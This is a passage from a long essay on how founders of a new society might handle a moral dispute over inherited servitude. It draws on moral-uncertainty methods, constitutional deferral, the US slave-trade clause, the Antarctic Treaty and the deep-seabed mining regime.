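The founders should refuse in the first case, compromise in the second and grant everything in the third. The decision depends on how the stakes of the two views compare, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure that. One method that MacAskill and his co-authors discuss, variance voting, rescales the views so that the scores on each are equally spread out. Here the spreads are already almost equal, so the founders would refuse. But someone who thinks a child's freedom matters far more than a community's independence will object that the method rules out that difference by assumption.

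A parliamentary approach avoids comparing scores between moral views, because each side uses only its own. Its founders imagine a parliament in which each view has seats in proportion to its credence and its delegates bargain with the others. Bostrom's negotiating model, under which a random participant takes control if talks fail, is of this general kind. Under that rule, delegates for the freedom view have an 80% chance of control, so failed talks are worth 8 to them and 2 to the community delegates. The compromise is worth 4 to the community delegates but only 7 to the freedom delegates, who therefore reject it. Both sides would accept it only if the freedom view had between 60% and 70% of the seats.

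Delegates might also trade votes across issues, which would help those with a minority view who cared intensely about one issue. But under Bostrom's rule, delegates for the worst views can still extort concessions from the rest, like the 1% in the earlier example who want to create a hell. The parliament also doesn't represent people, since seats depend on how plausible the founders find each view. A servitude movement with a hundred million members would get no more seats than one with ten if the founders found its view equally implausible either way.

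### Where the advice differs

All three approaches support refusing servitude itself. Descartes would follow the sensible people around him, and Gutmann and Thompson would refuse because the children could reasonably reject it. Founders who were 99% sure of the freedom view and went by expected choiceworthiness would also refuse, unless the stakes on the community view were more than about 74 times as high. That exception is a weakness, because the group could claim that its cause matters a million times more than anything else. Gutmann and Thompson would give that claim no weight unless the group could justify it to the people who would have to serve.

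The approaches disagree more about the priests. Descartes would choose the moderate option where respectable opinions differ, which here is the compromise. Gutmann and Thompson would probably reach something similar, letting the priests keep their rites and rank but giving their children a right to leave. They would also insist on a public explanation that the priests could understand. Expected choiceworthiness could favour any of the three options, and the founders could work out which one in private, without consulting the priests.

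The approaches also differ on when to change course. If the stakes on the community view are four times as high, the compromise is best only while the founders' credence in the freedom view is between about 77% and 84%. At 85% they should refuse, and at 75% they should grant the whole request. A few persuasive speeches could shift their credence that far in either direction. Descartes's warning against turning for slight reasons is useful here, and the calculation can include it. At 85%, refusal beats the compromise by only 0.15 points, so founders who have already adopted the compromise should keep it if changing the rules would do more harm than that.

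### Can people act firmly on a judgment they may revise?

People may enforce a provisional rule half-heartedly. Guards may take fewer risks for an exclusion that might end next year, and the group may start recruiting servants in the hope that it does. But officials routinely enforce taxes that a new parliament could abolish, and they can do their job without sharing the reviewers' doubts. Descartes had to both act and doubt, but the founders can assign acting and doubting to different people. They should also avoid arguing about the exclusion all the time. Gutmann and Thompson want a decision to stand for a while and don't think every law needs constant public debate.

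A more serious objection is that victims cannot wait for the inquiry to end. Sandel (1994), reviewing Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, asks how people who set aside their deeper moral views in politics can still oppose slavery. He compares them with Stephen Douglas, the American senator who wanted national politics to stay neutral on slavery. If the founders allowed servitude for two centuries while they studied it, about eight generations of servants would live and die under a policy the founders called temporary.

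This is a strong argument against provisional permission, but it does not count against provisional exclusion, which protects the children from the start. A mistaken exclusion would also permanently harm the group's living members, but they would at least keep their own freedom.

The group still has to obey a decision it rejects. Imbrisevic, in *The Provisionality of Deliberative Democracy*, argues that calling decisions provisional hides a moral gap between deliberating and deciding, because someone must decide even against considerable opposition. He also doubts that deliberation will gradually remove its own biases. He is right that a future review cannot justify what the founders do today. They need reasons good enough to justify refusing now.

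Finally, people can be completely convinced of something and still let others challenge it, as mathematicians do with a proof they no longer doubt. This matters because some convictions seem to lose their meaning when people hold them tentatively. Someone who tells a former servant that her freedom reflects the current best estimate has missed something important about the wrong done to her. Gutmann and Thompson argue that truths called self-evident deserve that status in politics only if they can withstand public challenge. The founders can therefore say without qualification that inherited servitude is wrong, and still answer anyone who brings a new argument for it.

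Keeping the review open may be part of what justifies acting firmly. MacAskill and his co-authors describe Susan, who must choose between an act she knows is slightly wrong and two others, each equally likely to be right or deeply wrong. They commend her for choosing the slightly wrong act, but only because she has done her best to find out which act is right. Certainty alone would not have excused her. By the same standard, founders who enforced a refusal for two centuries without ever hearing the group's case would have a poor excuse if they had drawn the line in the wrong place.

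## What happened when constitution-makers postponed a moral dispute?

Founders who can't agree about inherited servitude could leave the question for later, as the drafters of national constitutions have often done with moral disputes. In one famous case the drafters postponed a dispute over the slave trade, and we know how it turned out.

### Why drafters leave things undecided

Constitution drafters sometimes raise an issue in the text but leave the decision to someone else, a practice Ginsburg and Dixon (2011) study in *Deciding not to decide*. Drafters can do this with vague wording, which in practice often hands the matter to judges, or with a clause providing that the legislature will settle it "by law". Ginsburg and Dixon looked for "by law" clauses on 120 topics in 981 constitutions, and found that 59% of the constitutions had at least one.

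These clauses vary in how much they leave open. Some require the legislature to regulate and leave open only how, while others also let it decide whether to regulate. Drafters can also restrict the possible answers. Burundi's 1962 constitution left citizenship entirely to ordinary law, whereas Nepal's 1959 constitution gave every citizen over 21 a vote and left only details such as residence and disqualification to the legislature. The founders could similarly rule out inherited servitude themselves and let a later council decide what adult servants may agree to.

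Ginsburg and Dixon argue that constitution-makers defer decisions to reduce two kinds of cost. Decision costs are the costs of reaching an agreement, including the risk that talks collapse. In 2010, Kenya's drafters added a clause on abortion, which the constitution had not previously mentioned. Churches then campaigned against the entire document, and many observers feared that it would fail, but 67% of voters approved it. Error costs arise when a rule turns out badly because the drafters knew too little or circumstances changed. South Africa's 1996 constitution required the state to widen access to land but left the method to parliament, so ministers could change the system of grants as they learned which kinds of farm were viable.

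Constitutions that defer more also seem to last longer. In Ginsburg and Dixon's statistical model, each additional "by law" clause is associated with about a 5% lower risk of replacement. The model controls for wealth indicators, democracy and ethnic divisions, but countries that trust their legislatures with hard questions may be more stable for other reasons.

In several of the examples of failure, nobody ever made the postponed decision. Afghanistan's 1964 constitution allowed new political parties, but the law to implement this was never enacted, and a coup followed in 1973. Brazil's 1988 constitution needed 314 new laws, by one count, and a fragmented congress left many of the questions to the president, the courts and the states. Iraq's drafters left parliament to decide much of how oil revenue would be shared. Parliament still hadn't passed an oil law in 2010, and meanwhile the Kurdish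 region claimed the authority to pass its own.

Requiring a review doesn't necessarily help, because reviews are hard to time. Iraq's constitution called for a committee to propose amendments within four months, when the original disagreements were as strong as ever. The committee took nearly a year to form, and its proposals stalled in parliament. In Canada, the clause that lets legislatures override certain rights was very controversial in 1982. By 2006 it was so established that a party leader's proposal to prevent its use attracted little support. A review of an exclusion could likewise come too early, before anybody has changed their mind, or too late, after everybody has got used to the result.

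Ginsburg and Dixon recommend interim rules for high-stakes questions. Australia's constitutional drafters wrote interim rules for federal elections. Parliament replaced some of them after a year and others only after seventeen, and the delay had no practical consequences. But Australians could tolerate those interim rules. In a moral dispute, people often disagree about the interim rule for the same reasons they disagree about the permanent one.

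### Constitutions with an expiry date

Drafters can also decide a question temporarily. Varol (2016), in *Constituciones temporales*, the Spanish translation of a 2014 article, examines constitutions and individual clauses that lapse on a set date unless people re-enact them through the normal amendment procedure. South Africa's 1994 constitution, for example, was to last only until a permanent one replaced it. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, when a new generation has taken over. Later researchers found that national constitutions last about that long in practice.

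Varol thinks temporary constitutions have four main uses. They let people experiment when mistakes would do serious harm, make agreement easier because no concession is permanent, and reduce the control that dead drafters have over the living. The fourth use matters most for exclusions. Temporary constitutions can correct for the biases of people who write just after a war or revolution, when the latest danger seems more important than anything else. If the founders had just fought a war against slaveholders, they might well write a rule against servitude so broad that it also excluded the hereditary priests. With an expiry date, somebody would have to review the rule once tempers had cooled.

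However, people in power may use temporary measures to escape scrutiny. *Temporary Constitutional Amendments as a Means to Undermine the Democratic Order* (2018), an article on Israel's experience, calls this "abusive temporary constitutionalism". An Israeli government falls if it fails to pass its budget, so a yearly budget gives its opponents a yearly chance to remove it. In 2009 the Knesset, Israel's parliament, temporarily switched to two-year budgets, and it later extended the arrangement. In 2013 the chair of its finance committee promised that all budgets would be annual from 2015, but in 2016 the Knesset adopted another two-year budget. The government returned to a one-year budget only after a Supreme Court ruling in 2017.

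### Twenty years of protection for the slave trade

Varol cites the slave-trade clause of the United States Constitution as an example of a temporary provision, as do Ginsburg and Dixon. At the convention of 1787, the southern delegates agreed that Congress could regulate commerce by a simple majority instead of two-thirds. In return, Congress could not ban the slave trade for twenty years. The clause avoids the word "slave". It bars Congress from prohibiting, before 1808, the "migration or importation" of "such persons" as the existing states choose to admit, and allows a tax of up to ten dollars per person.

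The drafters also forbade any amendment to this clause before 1808. *Section 14*, a legal analysis of how constitutions can amend themselves, points out that the ban on amendment expired automatically, without a vote to remove it. Congress banned the import of slaves from the first day it was allowed to.

In a narrow sense, then, the deferral worked. But until 1808 the trade stayed legal under federal law wherever a state permitted it. Slave traders used the interval to land more captives, and the ban did not free those already there. The enslaved population grew much larger over the twenty years, and it kept growing afterwards because the children of enslaved mothers were born slaves. The date applied only to imports, and the drafters set none for inherited slavery. If the founders made the same mistake, they would forbid the servitude group to recruit new servants after fifty years but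 let it keep the children of the old ones.

The delay also affected who held power. Another clause counted three-fifths of a state's enslaved people when allotting seats in the House of Representatives, so each captive landed could add to the slaveholders' influence. Some historians think the southern delegates expected settlers to move mainly to the southwest, giving the South control of Congress by the time the slave-trade clause expired. Instead, population growth favoured the northwest. The southern delegates had also won a ban on taxing exports without realising that taxes on imports would have much the same effect. Ginsburg and Dixon conclude that the South got a bad deal.

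That may be right about the bargain from the South's side, but it leaves out the people the bargain was about. The slaveholders' misjudgment of where settlers would go did not help a captive landed in 1800. Error costs could include harm to people who had no part in the talks, but somebody would have to insist on counting it. The servants' children in the founders' settlement are in the same position.

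The bargain has a serious defence. Without it, some southern states might have stayed out of the union, and Congress would then have had no power to stop their trade in 1808 or later. Ginsburg and Dixon also mention that many of the framers did not expect the controversy over slavery to last much beyond the twenty years. A delegate who believed both things could reasonably have accepted the clause. But nothing in the clause made slavery more likely to fade away, and Americans eventually settled the question through a civil war. People who postpone a question because they expect the problem to fade should at least avoid making it bigger.

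### Keeping slavery off the agenda

By the 1830s, opponents of slavery were petitioning Congress to abolish it in the District of Columbia. *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* (Jenkins and Stewart, 2003) describes Congress as the main place where North and South fought over their interests before the Civil War. In 1836 Henry Laurens Pinckney of South Carolina introduced a resolution under which the House of Representatives would set these petitions aside. According to MTSU's *Gag Rule in Congress*, northern Democrats supported this "gag rule" because they thought the petitions endangered the union and took up too much time. DocsTeach explains that under the rule the House did not read the petitions aloud, print them or send them to a committee. From 1840 it refused to accept them at all.

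In his essay *Gag Rules or the Politics of Omission*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes considers when a group is wise to avoid a subject. People who would fight over one subject may be able to cooperate on many others if they leave it alone. Governments that stay out of religious doctrine, for example, can avoid a quarrel that nobody would win. But Holmes also argues that such silences usually favour one side of the suppressed dispute. In 1836 silence favoured the slaveholders, because slavery was already legal in the capital and would continue if the House never discussed it. The enslaved people had no vote in electing Congress.

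The rule didn't even quiet the dispute. *Meaning of the right of petition*, a dissertation on northern opinion, describes how it led to more petitions, encouraged the abolitionists and outraged northern newspapers. *Causal inference and American political development* explains that opponents managed to present it as an attack on white northerners' own right to petition. By December 1844 so many northern Democrats feared their voters that the House dropped the rule. DocsTeach credits former president John Quincy Adams, who had long fought the rule in the House and argued that it was unconstitutional whatever one thought of slavery. Adams probably supplied the argument that northern Democrats accepted under pressure from their voters.

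Either way, the House reopened the debate because the rule had begun to restrict the rights of voters, not out of concern for the slaves. An excluded group might likewise get a hearing only once its exclusion caused problems for everyone else, which could take a very long time if the group was small and far away.

Holmes's point also applies to the founders. A ban on discussing servitude mainly hurts the group that favors it if servitude is forbidden while the founders wait, and mainly hurts the servants if it is allowed.

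### Israel's unfinished constitution

Some drafters have postponed a decision while leaving people free to argue about it. *Constitution-writing in deeply divided societies* (Lerner, 2010) examines countries whose citizens disagreed about what kind of state they wanted. Lerner thinks such disputes are especially hard to settle because the parties can't meet halfway, as they can when they disagree about money or land. In her cases, the drafters made firm decisions about institutions such as parliament but left questions about the state's identity to ordinary politics.

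In Israel, the main dispute was whether the state should be secular or have a Jewish religious character. Orthodox members of the Knesset warned that a secular constitution could start a war of cultures, and the country had recently come out of eighteen months of fighting with its neighbours. In June 1950 the Knesset decided by 50 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, to write the constitution in stages. It would pass separate Basic Laws and eventually combine them into one document. Religious parties held only 16 of the 120 seats, so most of the votes for delay came from other members.

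The decision probably helped avoid a dangerous clash, but the interim arrangements were far from neutral. Religious courts had sole control over marriage and divorce. According to Lerner, husbands could refuse a divorce, which prevented thousands of women from remarrying, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis could not legally marry or divorce because there was no civil procedure. Non-Jewish citizens, about a fifth of the population, took no part in the constitutional debates of the first decades.

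The dispute persisted. Between 2003 and 2006, a Knesset committee tried to draft a constitution by wide consent, but ended up listing the points on which Israelis disagreed. By 2018, as *Temporary Constitutional Amendments as a Means to Undermine the Democratic Order* describes, Israel still had a set of Basic Laws instead of a single document. The Supreme Court had treated them as a constitution since a 1995 ruling and had struck down some ordinary laws. But any government with a stable majority could amend even the more rigid Basic Laws. The Knesset had left the decision to a future consensus, but in practice judges and governing coalitions made much of it.

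### India's uniform civil code

India's drafters finished their constitution in 1949 but left several disputes open, including whether all citizens should live under the same law on marriage, divorce and inheritance. Muslims who had stayed in India after the riots of partition feared for their identity. To reassure them, the drafters put Article 44, which directs the state to try to secure a uniform civil code, among the principles that no court can enforce.

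In 1955 and 1956 parliament reformed Hindu law and left Muslim law largely as it was. Thirty years later, in the Shah Bano case, the Supreme Court upheld a divorced Muslim woman's right to maintenance from her former husband and called for a uniform code. Islamic authorities saw the ruling as an attempt to absorb Muslims into a Hindu nation. To calm them, the government passed a law in 1986 that took divorced Muslim women out of the general maintenance provision that Shah Bano had relied on.

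In 1994 India's Supreme Court refused to order the government to introduce a uniform code, and left the matter to the legislature. Two years later it remarked that introducing such a law all at once might harm the unity of the nation. When Lerner wrote in 2010, sixty years after the constitution took effect, India still hadn't implemented the code. She argues that such informal arrangements can be harder to change than a written constitution, because they have no set procedure for amendment.

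India's drafters also postponed two disputes about language. They made Hindi the official language, kept English in official use, and told parliament to revisit the question after fifteen years. English then became more established in government and business. After violent riots in non-Hindi-speaking states in the 1960s, parliament gave up on a single national language. The fixed date had not made the decision any easier. The drafters also left open whether state boundaries should follow language, but they allowed parliament to redraw the boundaries by a simple majority. After a commission reported in 1955, parliament redrew them to fit the linguistic communities. The people who wanted this change were already organised and needed only that majority.

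Deciding at once could have been much worse than postponing. Lerner notes that in Sri Lanka, Sinhalese politicians stopped the use of English for government posts, a decision often blamed for helping to turn Tamil separatism into a long and bloody war.

### What made the difference

The table compares these cases and Ireland's 1922 constitution on four features. Lerner describes the Irish constitution as incorporating contradictory British and Irish positions. One article derived all authority from the Irish people, while others made the British king head of state.

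| Question postponed | Rule in the meantime | Fixed date | Who gained strength | Voice of those harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American slave trade | Legal where states allowed it | 1808 | Slaveholders, but the North more than they expected | None |
| Slavery in the American capital | Legal | None | Slaveholders, until the gag rule backfired | Only through sympathisers |
| Religion and state in Israel | Religious courts control marriage | None | Religious courts, later also judges and coalitions | Women could vote, but non-Jews were left out of the debates |
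| India's civil code | Separate religious laws | None | Religious authorities | Women could vote and sue |
| India's national language | Hindi and English | Review after 15 years | Users of English | Speakers of other languages could vote and protest |
| British authority in Ireland | Contradictory clauses | None | Irish nationalists | An elected Irish parliament |

Which side grows stronger during a delay seems to matter more than whether the delay has a fixed end. A fixed date made a difference in 1808 because a majority in Congress was ready to use its new power. In India the date only required parliament to revisit the language question, and by then the opponents of Hindi were at least as determined as before. Ireland had no date, but the balance of power moved steadily against Britain, and within fifteen years the Irish had removed the king from their constitution.

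The women in India and Israel could speak for themselves but still lost to better organised religious leaders. This should worry founders who hope that the right to leave or complain will protect servants. A voice is valuable, but a person may also need allies who would lose votes by ignoring her, as the northern Democrats did in 1844.

Lerner thinks deferral succeeded in her three countries, to the extent it did, because each built strong courts and a strong parliament. In a fragile state, unresolved disputes can turn violent again. In *Living to Fight Another Day*, a study of judges who put off difficult rulings, Dixon and Issacharoff (2016) likewise warn that delay sometimes only postpones an inevitable conflict. The founders of a new settlement could not count on having strong courts and a strong parliament at the start, which is a reason to leave fewer explosive questions unresolved.

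The constitution-makers who postponed a decision mostly let an existing practice continue, such as the slave trade or religious courts, because they lacked the agreement needed to stop it. The servitude group's society does not exist yet, so the founders can refuse it for now without ending an established practice. Protecting the children this way would be much easier politically than stopping the slave trade would have been for the Americans in 1787. The founders will lose that advantage if they let the group start building while they deliberate.

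## Can a disputed claim be set aside without anyone gaining from the delay?

If nobody has started building on the disputed one per cent, the founders can still agree that nothing anyone does there during the wait will count for or against any claim. Twelve governments accepted a similar rule for a whole continent when they signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which took effect in 1961. The different arrangement that most countries have tried for the deep seabed now looks much less secure.

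### Article IV, clause by clause

Seven of the twelve governments claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of their claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and Russia keep what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", grounds on which they might claim territory later.

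Article IV lets all of these states keep their positions. In plain words, it provides that:

1. A state that already claims territory does not give up its claim by signing.
2. A state that has grounds for a claim, for example from its citizens' earlier activities in Antarctica, keeps those grounds.
3. Signing does not affect whether a state recognises anyone else's claim.
4. Nothing that anyone does while the treaty is in force can support a claim, count against one or create sovereignty.
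5. Nobody may make a new claim, or enlarge an old one, while the treaty is in force.

The provisions on existing positions made signing easy, because two states with overlapping claims could both join without conceding anything. The rule about conduct removes the reward for occupying land during the wait.

An example with invented numbers shows how Article IV removes the incentive to build a station only to strengthen a claim. Two states have even chances of eventually getting a territory worth 20 to either of them, and a station costs 2. If occupation counts, a state with the only station has a 70% chance of getting the territory, so building alone is worth 14 − 2 = 12, compared with 10 if neither builds. A state whose rival has already built gets 6 if it does nothing and 8 if it builds too. Both states therefore build, and each ends up with 8 instead of 10. Under Article IV the odds stay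 even whatever anyone builds, so a state that builds only to help its claim wastes 2.

The rule also protects states that do nothing. A claimant can close its station, or tolerate a rival's station on land it claims, without weakening its case. It doesn't need to evict the rival to show that it still objects.

The ban on new claims leaves some hard cases. A state might argue that the seabed off its claimed coast was always part of its claim, while other states call this an enlargement. The treaty doesn't define "enlargement", and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents.

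### Stations still have their uses

Building a station can earn a state a vote, though not territory. The original twelve states may always attend the treaty's decision-making meetings. A state that joins later may take part only while it does substantial research in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. These participants are called consultative parties, and each has a veto because measures need the approval of all of them. If a vote is worth 3 to a newcomer and a station costs 2, the station is worth building after all.

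This reward does less harm than the one it replaced, since a state can gain a vote without taking away another's, and states must share their scientific results freely. But it favours states that can afford polar research. If the founders gave a say over the disputed one per cent to anyone who ran a research programme there, rich people would soon outvote everyone else.

Stations might also become valuable if the treaty collapsed. The wording suggests that a state could never cite what it did in Antarctica while the treaty was in force, even after it had ended. But the state would still have people and buildings there, and its rivals might have to negotiate with it. The freeze therefore discourages occupation only as long as states expect it to last. In the example, a station raises the expected value of a state's claim by 4 if occupation counts, so a state that expects the treaty to collapse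 will build if it thinks occupation is more than 50% likely to count.

Leaving the treaty is slow, which helps because other states get at least four years' warning. Since 1991, any consultative party has been able to call a conference to review the treaty. If an amendment approved there has not taken effect within two years, any state may leave after giving two years' notice.

### The mining ban and 2048

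Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty deals with who owns the land, but it does not stop anyone from using up the resources. A state that mined Antarctica would gain no sovereignty but would still have the ore. In 1988, after six years of talks, governments adopted a convention that would have allowed mining under strict controls. It could take effect only if every state with a territorial claim joined. In May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that Australia would not sign, and the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, joined him in August. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* (2016) says this shocked the other members.

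Australia and France could stop the convention because they were claimants, even though Article IV leaves open whether they own anything. So a frozen claim can still give its holder a great deal of bargaining power. Their veto happened to protect the environment. But if every change to the rules for the one per cent needed the servitude group's consent, the group could use its frozen claim to block safeguards for children.

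Governments then took less than a year to negotiate the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), usually called the Madrid Protocol. It makes Antarctica a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and bans all mineral activity except scientific research.

This ban has no expiry date, though people often report that it ends in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban" a common misconception. The protocol took effect on 14 January 1998, and for its first fifty years the consultative parties can lift the ban only unanimously. After that, Article 25 lets any one of them request a review conference, and the ban continues if none does.

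Even then, lifting the ban at a conference would be hard. Most of the parties would have to agree, including three quarters of the states that were consultative parties in 1991. The change would take effect only after three quarters of the current consultative parties had ratified it, including all of the 1991 group. Binding rules to control mining would also have to be in force. The ban therefore resembles a provisional exclusion that stays in place unless a review succeeds, rather than one with a sunset clause.

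However, the United States insisted during the negotiations on a way for parties to leave the protocol. If a conference adopts a change and it has not taken effect within three years, any party may withdraw by giving two years' notice. The mining ban is therefore easier to escape than the thresholds for lifting it suggest. A state that left the protocol but stayed in the main treaty would still be bound by Article IV, so it could take minerals but could not use its mine to claim the land.

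The mistaken belief that the Antarctic mining ban expires in 2048 could do harm, because it would give companies a reason to prepare for mining and governments a reason to position themselves. Offshore Energy's *Antarctic Treaty Parties Stand Firm behind Antarctic Mining Ban* reports that the 29 consultative parties unanimously resolved in 2016 to keep the ban, partly in response to reports that it would expire. Founders who set a date for reviewing an exclusion should likewise expect many people to mistake it for the date the exclusion ends.

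### The seabed

The seabed beyond national jurisdiction covers about 54% of the world's ocean floor, according to The Gleaner's *Deep-sea mining and the risks beneath the surface* (2026). Parts of it hold polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of rock that contain cobalt, copper, manganese and nickel and take millions of years to form. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, agreed in 1982 and in force since 1994, this seabed is the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority regulates any mining there on behalf of its 172 members.

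Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves the question of ownership open, while the "common heritage" principle largely settles it for the seabed. A state that dislikes that outcome has a reason to stay out of the convention, and the United States has never ratified it. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which licenses seabed mining under American law, regards mining in international waters as a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests.

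The authority has allowed companies to explore but not to mine. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that it has approved 32 exploration contracts since 2001. Seventeen of them cover 1.23 million square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule-rich part of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico.

Members have spent more than a decade negotiating a mining code, which would set the rules for commercial extraction. In March 2026 they still disagreed about how to share the benefits, who would be liable for damage and how to compensate for environmental harm, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). The annual session ended in the summer without a code. A duty to review does little if the body under review can keep postponing it, and blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reports that members again postponed an overdue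 review of whether the authority is doing its job.

More than 45 states now want a pause on deep-sea mining. The Gleaner lists three conditions for ending it: enough peer-reviewed science on how deep-sea ecosystems would respond, a credible demonstration that mining can avoid irreversible harm, and evidence that humanity as a whole would benefit fairly. Unlike a pause with a fixed end date, a pause with conditions cannot expire before anyone has learned anything. But people will disagree about whether the conditions have been met, especially the one about fairness. And if mining always destroys nodules that took millions of years to form, the condition about irreversible harm may amount to a permanent ban.

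### Mining outside the agreement

In 1980, during the talks on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the United States passed a law allowing its companies to explore and mine the international seabed. Congress meant it as an interim measure, but it is still in force 46 years later. A party that controls an interim rule can come to rely on it instead of an agreement, and the better the rule serves that party, the less reason it has to compromise.

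In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed mining. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, up from 25,000 in its earlier application. It also reports that NOAA found in May that the application met the law's requirements. In November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December.

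Other companies have followed. Alberts and Alegría calculate that companies have sought or obtained American rights to an area of the zone about half the size of what the authority has set aside for mining. Most of them applied within the past year and a half. Some of the areas overlap with the authority's exploration contracts, or with areas it reserves for future mining and the benefit of developing countries. The authority and the European Commission dispute the legal basis for American permits, and conservation groups have sued NOAA over one of The Metals Company's applications. The United States also sold its first seabed mining leases in November 2026, near American Samoa, but these are in American waters, outside the authority's jurisdiction. By the end of that month, nobody had started commercial seabed mining anywhere.

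The Metals Company's case shows how a party can gain from a delay without openly breaking the freeze. Its American application covers part of the area that its subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold under exploration contracts with the authority. In *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026), the company welcomes being able to reuse exploration data when it applies to mine. What it learned while the authority was holding mining back may therefore help it mine without the authority's permission. The authority is examining whether such contractors have broken their obligations.

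The length of the wait has also become an argument for ending it. Kim Doster, a NOAA spokeswoman, told Alberts and Alegría that experts had 46 years to study the issue and express their concerns. A servitude group could make the same argument after two centuries, even if nobody had studied the issue in that time.

One party's impatience can shorten the wait for everyone else. Leticia Carvalho, who heads the International Seabed Authority, once thought the mining code might take several more years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* reports that she then set a target of the end of 2026, partly in reaction to Trump's policy. The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?* cites experts who feared the rush would produce sloppy rules. The authority's members look very unlikely to meet the target, but they now have to choose between hurried rules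 and the risk that mining starts without any.

### Why Antarctica has been easier

The two arrangements differ in at least six ways.

| | Antarctica | International seabed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the minerals | Uncertain | By some estimates, more than all reserves on land |
| Cost of access | Very high | High, and perhaps more than the minerals would earn |
| Monitoring | Consultative parties may inspect any station at any time | Regulators need contractors' cooperation |
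| Powerful states | The United States and the Soviet Union signed at the start | The United States never ratified |
| Who owns it | Left open | The common heritage of humankind |
| What people learn meanwhile | States must share scientific results | Companies can use their data to apply for permits |

The value of the minerals and the cost of extracting them probably explain much of why Antarctica and the deep seabed remain unmined. No company appears to be close to mining in Antarctica, so the ban there has not yet had to stop anyone ready to start. It may look much weaker if prices rise and the technology improves. The high cost of deep-sea mining may also have done more than the law to keep the nodules on the seabed so far.

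Monitoring seems to matter less. Inspection in Antarctica is unusually open, since observers may go anywhere without asking. A NOAA official quoted in van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* accepts that remote monitoring on the seabed cannot work well unless regulators and contractors coordinate. But NOAA publishes many of the applications, so other states already know what the United States intends, and they still have not been able to stop it.

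The most important difference is probably that a powerful state stayed outside the seabed agreement and had its own law ready, but we can't be sure from two cases that differ in so many ways. The terms also helped determine who joined. The Antarctic Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep whatever grounds they had for future claims, so they gave up little by signing. Joining the convention would have required the United States to accept that the seabed belongs to everyone. Founders who want a powerful group to join a freeze should therefore avoid writing their preferred verdict into it.

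### Are claims about values like claims to territory?

The founders could copy much of Article IV. The servitude group would keep its claim, and the others would not recognise it. The rule would have to prevent both the group and its neighbours from gaining a right to the one per cent by living on it or spending money on it.

In the earlier calculation about the hereditary priests, provisional exclusion had an expected loss of 47 when its chance of becoming irreversible was 0.4. If a conduct rule reduced that chance to 0.1, the loss would fall to 38. But this works only if people obey the rule. Families who have lived somewhere for a century will resist leaving, whatever their ancestors signed. It would be safer to keep the land empty, or to allow only uses that everyone accepts and that are easy to end, such as scientific research in Antarctica.

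Servitude is also more like mining than like building a station, because evicting the masters later would not undo the harm. So the founders would still need the interim ban discussed earlier, just as Antarctica needed the Madrid Protocol's mining ban as well as Article IV.

The conduct rule fits values less well than territory. A state that builds a station to support its claim reveals little about whether it deserves the land, so ignoring the station loses almost nothing. But how a group treats people may reveal a lot about whether its values deserve a share. If the priests spend a century letting their children leave freely, and most of the children choose to stay, reviewers should take this into account. The founders could rule that possession counts for nothing but treatment of people may count for or against a claim. The priests might then behave well only in the hope of a share, but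 their children would still benefit.

Waiting is also easier for a state than for a person. Australia has lost little by leaving its Antarctic claim unsettled for more than sixty years, because the continent has no native population and the land is still there. But priests who ask for a share today may die before the review takes place.

The ban on new claims is the part of the Antarctic Treaty least suited to disputes about values. In 1959 governments knew fairly well who might want Antarctic territory, but nobody can list the values that people will hold in 500 years, or that new kinds of minds might hold. A similar ban would shut out all of those values in favour of whoever claimed first. The founders could instead let new groups register claims at any time during the wait, and give early claims no priority over late ones.

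## Do temporary powers and exclusions lapse?

An exclusion with a sunset clause, unlike the Antarctic mining ban, would end on a set date unless it was renewed. That may appeal to founders who fear excluding values wrongly. But critics have long suspected that people nearly always renew temporary measures. If so, the date would make little difference.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson makes the classic case for expiry in *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789. He starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no claim on it after death. A man can't pledge his land to pay his debts after he dies, because he could then spend what belongs to later people, and Jefferson thinks the same is true of a whole generation.

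Jefferson worked out the term from a table of deaths by the French naturalist Buffon. If people die at the ages in the table, half of the adults alive today will be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, he argued, most of the people who could have agreed to a law are gone, and enforcing it is "an act of force, and not of right".

Jefferson argues that laws should expire even though later generations could repeal them, because unequal representation, bribery and factions that capture assemblies make repeal much harder than it sounds. A law that expires automatically avoids these obstacles. This practical argument is more useful to the founders than the one about generations, since it applies however long people live. If people stopped ageing, half of the adults might never die, and Jefferson's calculation would then give no expiry date, even though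 people could still have learned a great deal since the law was passed.

Jefferson's principle also applies directly to the servitude group. He thinks it calls hereditary offices, authorities and privileges into question, because a legislature can authorise them only for its own time. The group's members could therefore commit themselves to servitude, but not their children. Jefferson, who owned slaves, did not draw this conclusion in the letter.

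### Madison's objections

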